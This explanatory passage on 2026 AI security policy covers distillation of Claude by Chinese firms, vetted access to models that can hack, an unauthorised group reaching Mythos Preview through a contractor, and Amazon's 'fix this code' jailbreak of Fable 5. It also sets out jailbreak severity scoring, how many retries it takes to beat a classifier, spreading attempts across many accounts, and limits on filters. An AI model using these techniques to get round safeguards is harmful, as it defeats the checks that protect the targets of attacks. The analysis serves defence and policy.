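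A ban does not affect the saved answers or the student model trained on them. Most of the companies in Anthropic's disclosure publish their models' weights. Once a student model's weights are published, anyone can download what it learned from Claude and Anthropic cannot withdraw it, though the student learns only part of what Claude can do.

How large a part is uncertain. According to AsiaOne, distillation does not reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, similarly wrote in an April 2026 memo that the copies fall short of the originals but sell at a lower price, according to the summary in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A distilled model also does not improve when the original does, unless its developer collects more of the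 original's answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

Safeguards do not carry over to a student model either, because Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring run only on the company's computers. The student might learn to refuse some requests if its training examples included refusals, but its developer can delete those examples.

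The loss of safeguards matters more if the student also learns skills its developer didn't ask about. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the saved exchanges contain little about either subject. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance at almost everything. This is plausible, but Anthropic's report gives no measurements, so readers can't tell whether the effect is large enough to help a capable attacker.

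### How much of the gap distillation explains

China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In talks with US officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

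The Chinese officials are right about distillation. It is not illegal, and American companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But a general defence of distillation does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about permission and fraud. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without its agreement, and the companies got those answers through false accounts.

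It is less clear how much distillation has helped. The US official said the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

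Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and critics of those restrictions cite strong Chinese models as evidence that they don't work. That evidence is weaker if much of those models' ability came from Claude. Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

Anthropic's counts show that the companies valued Claude's answers enough to go to great trouble to get them, but not how much the answers improved the resulting models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the Chinese companies could do for their own models. The evidence so far supports Alperovitch's claim well, but not Washington's stronger one.

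### What enforcement has achieved

Banning accounts has not stopped the largest campaigns. After Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts, some of which had also been carrying requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can ban them together.

Faster bans would still make distillation harder. At 667 exchanges per account, collecting 16 million exchanges takes 24,000 accounts. If Anthropic could close each account after 100 exchanges, it would take 160,000. Each new account needs an identity and a way to pay, and at some point a reseller would run short of one of them. Buying other people's transcripts would avoid this problem, but the buyer could not choose the questions.

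Limits on what the model will answer have had clearer results. In two cases, barred users got in but did not get the most dangerous help that Anthropic's best models could give. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to collect Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. The bird flu researcher used only older and weaker Claude models, on which Anthropic blocks such work less strictly.

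Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which it serves only to approved organisations. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but a reseller would find it much harder to pose as one of a few approved organisations than as a member of the public.

The benefits of sharing information are harder to measure. Anthropic passes technical clues to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and in February it said that industry partners had seen some of the same culprits on their own systems. Sharing should help against a company that spreads its requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. The three agencies recommend more sharing. Neither Anthropic disclosure gives a figure for how many accounts it has closed with the help of other companies' tips.

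In one 30-day sweep, Anthropic found about 35 research projects connected with institutions of hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science. The ban had failed to keep these institutions out, but if it had succeeded, it would mainly have stopped harmless work.

### What checks cost honest users

Anthropic does not ask every customer for identity documents, but it can demand them when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or a connection from a barred country. It bans accounts that fail the check. Its September report does not give the number of people the company has asked, how many were resellers, or how many honest customers lost their accounts.

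Even a fairly accurate system could inconvenience more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its warning signs flag 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would ask for documents from 21,600 fraudulent users and 99,760 honest ones, nearly five honest people for each fraudulent one. If a tenth of those honest people could not or would not provide an acceptable document, about 10,000 would lose access. Checking everyone would be fairer in one sense, but all 10 million users would have to provide documents, and the provider would hold a very large collection of passports.

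The burden also falls unevenly. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters were exploiting these routes most. Students and new companies often have the least paperwork to prove who they are, and independent security researchers may have good reasons to withhold their names.

Other defences affect customers without requiring anything from them. The summaries that protect Claude's reasoning from distillation also make it harder for an honest developer to see why the model made a mistake. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot edit the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. Some legitimate programs may have made such edits to save space or correct errors.

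The three agencies go further and advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for customers they suspect of distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data. This could work well against Alibaba, which would have to check millions of answers for damage. But a wrongly suspected hospital or engineering firm would also get worse answers and have no reason to distrust them. By contrast, customers get a notice when Anthropic's classifiers send a Fable 5 request to a weaker model.

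## Vetted access to Mythos and other cyber-capable models

Almost anyone can open a Claude account, and Anthropic then has to find the users it wants to exclude. For the models that help most with hacking, Anthropic and OpenAI instead use vetted access, which admits only users they have approved. This stops a reseller from opening another thousand accounts. It also requires someone to decide which defenders get the best tools, and the US government took a growing part in that decision during 2026.

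### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source programs and to stage practice attacks on their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

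Anthropic picked the members and did not publish a full list. On June 2, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and said more about its criteria. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). These criteria favour large organisations, which have the most to protect but also the most employees and contractors to monitor.

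The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so adding partners would not speed up repairs in proportion.

OpenAI released a restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview, and launched a programme called Daybreak in May. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still reviews every application, but individuals as well as companies can now apply.

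### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Some people outside Glasswing were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private Discord group that collected information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this on April 21, citing an anonymous source and documents. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

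One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave them a way into the contractor's systems. The group then guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic's addresses followed a guessable pattern, unlike the changing name of MIT's PGP directory.

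The group had access for at least two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the problem went further. The group used the model regularly, and Anthropic's monitoring had evidently not stopped them. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), they were building simple websites, so a system that looks for hacking may have had little to flag. After the story broke, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off.

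David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, but he gave no evidence for this. His explanation of the leak doesn't match the reported route. The group got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so stricter vetting of Glasswing members would not have kept them out.

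The group never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could close the group's access route once it learned of it, which Meta could not do after the Llama leak. The incident was still embarrassing because CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not have access to Mythos Preview at the time, although the NSA was reportedly using it.

### The government's part in choosing

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the government a role before a model reaches its first outside users. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier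 draft proposed 90 days, according to the Miami Herald. Participation is voluntary, and under its terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for US organisations that the government had approved by name.

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on June 26 the company began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to approve access one customer at a time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the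 limited release began.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI must have taken note of what had happened to Anthropic. It probably did, but fear of an export order can't be the whole explanation, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched its models off.

In July CNBC reported that the White House was now using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations got the leading models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

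The denial does not fully address CNBC's report. CNBC's anonymous sources described who receives a model, while the official was discussing whether a company may release one. A company could join voluntarily and still need approval for each partner. The executive order already provides for officials to help choose partners, so the disagreement is over who makes the final decision. Quartz (2026), summarising the same CNBC report, describes a plan the administration was moving towards rather than a rule in force.

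The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4. According to Fortune (2026), they are keeping secret which models the framework covers, its thresholds and the names of the trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited had to guess what it contained.

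There is a case for keeping the tests secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that AI companies could "game" benchmarks to get round regulation. That is harder if they can't see the questions. But this doesn't explain why the list of partners has to be secret. A hospital or security firm denied a model cannot tell whether the company or the government turned it down, or what it would have to change. The Center for American Progress adds that Congress never passed a law explicitly giving the president this power.

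### How access works in late 2026

On October 6, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list with three tiers and moved existing members into the highest one. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those OpenAI publishes for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2 and others, with the tightest limits of the three tiers |
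| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised practice attacks, building attack tools | The same models, with looser limits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | The same models, with the loosest limits |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking repairs | Some general models, with fewer refusals |
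| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised practice attacks, building attack tools | Specialised cyber models, with extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Mythos has become much easier to get. In April it was available to about 50 chosen organisations. An independent researcher can now apply with a passport and a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The price has also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens once the free usage ran out, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8. OpenAI is stricter about its specialised models, which it keeps out of Daybreak Blue. Blue members can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else.

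The checks get stricter with each tier. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Anthropic mentions no government role in the two lower tiers, so under its stated rules the government has less control over its customers than CNBC's report suggested.

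Both companies try to tie access to particular people. Anthropic allows each organisation up to 75 users in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic already rejects API keys from higher-tier customers in its console, and will do the same for Defense Access customers from December 15. A criminal who steals such a key from a vetted company could then not use it to get the programme's access. Some other protections depend on trust, because organisations only have to attest that they have them.

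Some safeguards remain after a user is approved. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in all tiers, and its biology safeguards stay in place. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse requests to find weak points in live systems. An intruder who got into a vetted account would therefore still face some restrictions.

Anthropic's usual 30-day logging also covers members, but some large customers were already exempt from data retention, and Anthropic lets them keep the exemption for internal work. This is a strange gap, because these customers can use the most dangerous capabilities with the fewest records of what they did.

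### What a short list leaves out

A provider can check a few hundred applicants properly and remove any that break the rules, which is an advantage over a public service. But limits on each organisation do not keep the total risk small. If every approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5% chance of at least one lapse. Across 200 such organisations, roughly the number Anthropic had announced by June, the chance is over 99%.

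Download checks on encryption software had the same problem, but a lapse there could not be undone. When a provider hosts the model, the harm depends on how quickly the provider notices the lapse. The two weeks of unauthorized access in April were harmless because the intruders wanted to build websites. A criminal group could have found and saved many software flaws in that time.

The list also leaves out most defenders. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if there were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members would be about 0.1 per cent of them. Membership is also a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete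 on access to models as well. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners.

Smaller defenders can use the model's results without getting access to the model. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Approved security firms can also use Mythos on a client's behalf, as long as the client receives only finished work and never prompts the model. A small water company can therefore get its software checked without employing a certified tester. The June executive order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models where appropriate.

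*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside researchers who test them will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks and other weaknesses. A very short list of vetted users may therefore leave a model's own safeguards less well tested.

Foreign defenders have the least certain access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models, even as it worked with Anthropic to extend Glasswing to more countries. Outsiders could not tell from the August framework whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. Anthropic's rules do not bar foreign applicants and accept some foreign credentials, such as Britain's CHECK scheme for security testers. But a European power company that wants Specialized Access needs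 a review involving the US government, whose June order cut foreign customers off from Mythos 5 within hours.

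## The "fix this code" jailbreak and what it unlocked

Anthropic vets the users of Mythos 5, but anyone can use Fable 5, which is the same model underneath. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using the hacking abilities that Mythos users get. The June 2026 export order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed one of those safeguards. Anthropic accepted that they had, but disagreed with the government about how much the bypass would help an attacker.

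### What Amazon's researchers did

Anthropic privately showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. In her post for Luta Security, she explains that the researchers asked three Claude models for a security review of open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. When they told it to "fix this code" instead, it complied, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

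Moussouris does not think this was a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain it and check the repair. But a repair also reveals the flaw. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the holes to patch them, so an attacker could use the same request to look for holes in someone else's code.

Anthropic says, though Moussouris's post does not, that in one case Fable 5 produced a proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to several people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output. One way to test a fix is to attack the program before and after applying it, and a script that does this also works against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

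Officials heard a more alarming version. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that researchers had found a way through Fable 5's guardrails and that this posed a cybersecurity risk, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. David Sacks defended the order in the belief that the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Those abilities go far beyond patching a file or anything in Moussouris's description. Kahn notes that Mythos can find several flaws and chain them together, potentially running a whole attack by itself.

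One possible explanation is that officials knew of more than the Amazon paper. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, refers to researchers at Amazon "and several other companies", but does not describe what the others found. Nolan's *A warning from Amazon* (2026) also lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the government's case, though it was the part officials defended in public.

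Moussouris was not a neutral choice of reviewer, since Anthropic picked her and she opposed the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That view of her may explain why her review didn't calm anyone in the White House, but it is no reason to doubt her description of the experiment.

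### The comparison with weaker models

In the two weeks after the order, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

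Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these because it is an open-weight model. An attacker could have run it privately, without an account or a jailbreak, and produced the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, at a time when it badly wanted its product back on sale. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, gave the result some outside support. After talking to technical staff involved in the dispute, he told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

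The comparison also covers only the flaws Amazon used, some of which were already public and the rest planted by the researchers. If eight models can all write one demonstration, that demonstration was easy. The result doesn't show what Fable 5 would have produced if asked to "fix this code" on a large program with undiscovered flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, which is probably true of the cases in the report. A test on harder code, run by someone other than Anthropic, would have been much more convincing.

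Stamos organised the security experts' open letter against the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security, and the total later reached nearly 150. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading the Amazon paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of security professionals' views on code review, but it can't confirm what happened in this experiment.

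SC Media also quotes two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's claims contradicted each other.

Korman has a point. If Fable 5 is no better than its rivals at finding flaws, defenders lose little when it is unavailable. If it is better, an attacker who gets around its safeguards also benefits. The signatories could answer that Fable 5 helps defenders mostly by finding ordinary flaws faster and more conveniently, while attackers would need the jailbreak to find rare and difficult ones. That answer is reasonable, but confirming it would require the same test on harder code, which is still missing.

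### The safety margin

Anthropic intended Fable 5's refusal to review code. Its guide to the model's cyber safeguards sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that the work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, practice attacks, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
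| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss some that are dangerous but look innocent. Anthropic therefore sets its classifier to also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The signatories of the open letter recalled that on launch day security professionals were joking about the model's caution.

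Not every narrow jailbreak does harm, because the classifier's safety margin includes requests that Anthropic would have been fairly happy to answer. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a request of this kind past the classifier. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks something the company really wants to block. Anthropic usually rates even these as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do little with a single behaviour. It worries most about universal jailbreaks.

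Anthropic considers the Amazon finding minor. This fits the flaws that Fable 5 identified, since other models could identify them too, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can also find, but has no such exception for writing exploits. By these categories, at least one of Amazon's results looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak, even if the attacker could have got the same result from Haiku.

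Fable 5's model card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with a model, had already described a more worrying jailbreak. CNAS, citing the card, reports that Britain's AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours of testing and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS does not make clear how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak unlocked, and Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Still, a method that works throughout a long hacking task seems more useful to an attacker than one that gets a file repaired.

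### Scoring the finding from CJS-0 to CJS-4

Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high severity to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

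The assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. Applied to the Amazon finding, they come out roughly like this:

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, but little beyond finding them |
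| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A three-word request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Very easily, since newspapers printed it in June |

The third and fourth scores would be fairly high, but they do not count because a capability gain score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. If Sacks was right and the technique opened up everything Mythos can do, capability gain and breadth would be near their maximum and the finding would probably reach CJS-4. The two sides in June were therefore at opposite ends of the scale, almost entirely because they disagreed about capability gain, which testers can check by giving the same tasks to other models.

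Anthropic illustrates this criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

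The baseline for scoring jailbreaks has risen a lot since June. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A jailbreak that unlocked basic exploit-building in Fable 5 would therefore have scored much higher in June than it would now. A lower score doesn't mean that victims of attacks are safer, because the scale measures only what the jailbreak adds and can fall even as hacking in general gets worse.

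Anthropic lets an assessor raise the calculated level, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. This guards against some understatement, but only if the original scores are honest, and the developer usually does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to score jailbreaks too low, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic had another reason, since it drafted the scale during a dispute in which a low score for the Amazon finding helped its case.

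Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale anyway, but they want an independent body to apply it. There was no such body in October 2025, when Barton-Cooper sent Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. By comparison, they find Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. However, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons still requires secrecy.

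CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA assess each jailbreak by reproducing it and trying it on models from several companies, a comparison Anthropic had to make for itself in June. CNAS proposes four criteria, three of which overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also keeps working through a long task. Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent, although depth made AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 look more serious than Amazon's.

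In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Like Anthropic's draft, the proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for two decades to rank flaws in ordinary software. A shared scale makes it harder for one company to invent a flattering definition, but members would still grade their own products unless they let someone else do it.

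### New ability or sensitive ability

Even with an agreed score, a government would still have to decide when to restrict a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests it could use. Under an incremental-risk test, the government asks whether a model lets an adversary do substantially more than they already could with what is available elsewhere. Under a capability-based test, it asks whether the model has a sensitive ability, such as writing exploits, regardless of what other models can do.

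The best argument for the incremental test is that restricting something people can get elsewhere does real harm for almost no benefit. American companies lose sales, allies and defenders lose a tool, and a determined attacker switches to another model. The first criterion of Anthropic's severity scale includes this test. The defence of the company in June also relied on the test, which the Amazon finding fails outright if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work.

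The best argument for the capability-based test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. A government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may get it too late. Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily. He adds that the test is much easier to apply. An official can confirm that a model writes exploits by asking it to write one, whereas the incremental test requires up-to-date knowledge of every other model, which the agencies may not have.

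The incremental test can also miss gradual increases in risk. If each new model is only slightly better at hacking than the best one already available, no single release would add enough to justify control, yet after ten releases attackers could be far more capable than at the start. To notice this, a government would have to compare each new model with the models available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with its current competitors.

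The argument about irreversibility is much stronger for published weights than for a served model, which the provider can still withdraw or fix. Waiting carried some risk even with Fable 5, because customers keep whatever they have already collected. But the risk was low enough that the government could take a few days to check the Amazon report against other models, and a check like that would usually make sense with a served model.

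The June order does not fit either test well. On the public evidence, the incremental test gives it little support. The capability-based test easily supports it, but would also have covered GPT-5.5 and many other models, and Lutnick named only Anthropic's. Hoefer complains that officials were choosing between the two tests implicitly, one enforcement action at a time, without a published standard linking testers' findings to the government's response.

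### The fix and the arithmetic of retries

The new classifier that Anthropic trained after the order blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. She was right about the downside, since the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Whether she was right that the behaviour can't be fixed depends on what counts as a fix. Fable 5 can still find flaws in code, because it has to recognise what is wrong before it can repair it. Anthropic has blocked one way of asking it to do so, and the 99% figure doesn't apply to ways that nobody has tried yet.

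Even if 99% of tries fail, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the highest value that fits Anthropic's figure, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%.

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
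| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

Someone testing an open-weight model at home can make 1,000 tries in an evening. A provider can stop a customer long before that. If it closed every account after five blocked tries, the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 5%. Making the classifier ten times better but allowing 100 tries would only lower it to 9.5%. A provider that can count blocked tries can therefore make jailbreaking slow and expensive without a perfect classifier.

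An attacker can get around a limit on tries per account by using more accounts. With 20 accounts and five tries on each, the attacker is back to 100 tries and a 63% chance of success. Moonshot used thousands of accounts to reach Claude, far more than this would take. Vetted access works better here because an approved organisation that loses access can't quickly return under another name.

A five-block limit would also catch honest people. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless debugging requests, and a programmer sends 50 a day. She would have about a 40% chance of being blocked at least once each day and would reach five blocks in about ten days. The more harmless requests a provider blocks as a safety margin, the less it learns about a customer from each block, so it has to look at what the customer asked for and how the requests changed. This takes longer than counting blocks.

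Real tries are also not independent. Sending the same prompt 100 times will often get the same result 100 times, which makes the attacker's chance of success lower than the formula suggests. But an attacker who changes the prompt after each block can learn from the failures, so later tries may do better than the first. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that improves an attack using only a served model's replies. CNAS regards it as the strongest jailbreaking approach at the time and says it made jailbreaks easier to find. Counting failures matters even more against a method like this, because it uses them to improve the attack.

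How much each successful jailbreak unlocks also matters. If a break-in takes ten steps that the classifier blocks, and each try at a step succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average, or roughly 200 accounts under the five-block limit. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work because the same prompt keeps working, so Anthropic worries much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

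### The demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak

In June, Wired reported a government demand that Fable 5 be impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic had said before the launch that no provider could currently offer perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and it now says that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a mathematical reason to think it is right about filters. A provider runs its filter on every request, so the filter has to use much less compute than the model. The model can therefore do some calculations that the filter can't. In principle, a user could hide a forbidden request inside a puzzle that requires such a calculation. The model would solve the puzzle and find the request, but the filter would have no practical way to tell the prompt from a harmless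 one.

They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models every efficient prompt filter fails in this way. They also describe a setting in which filtering the answers is just as hard. They conclude that a filter outside the model cannot guarantee safety, which must depend partly on the model's own judgment.

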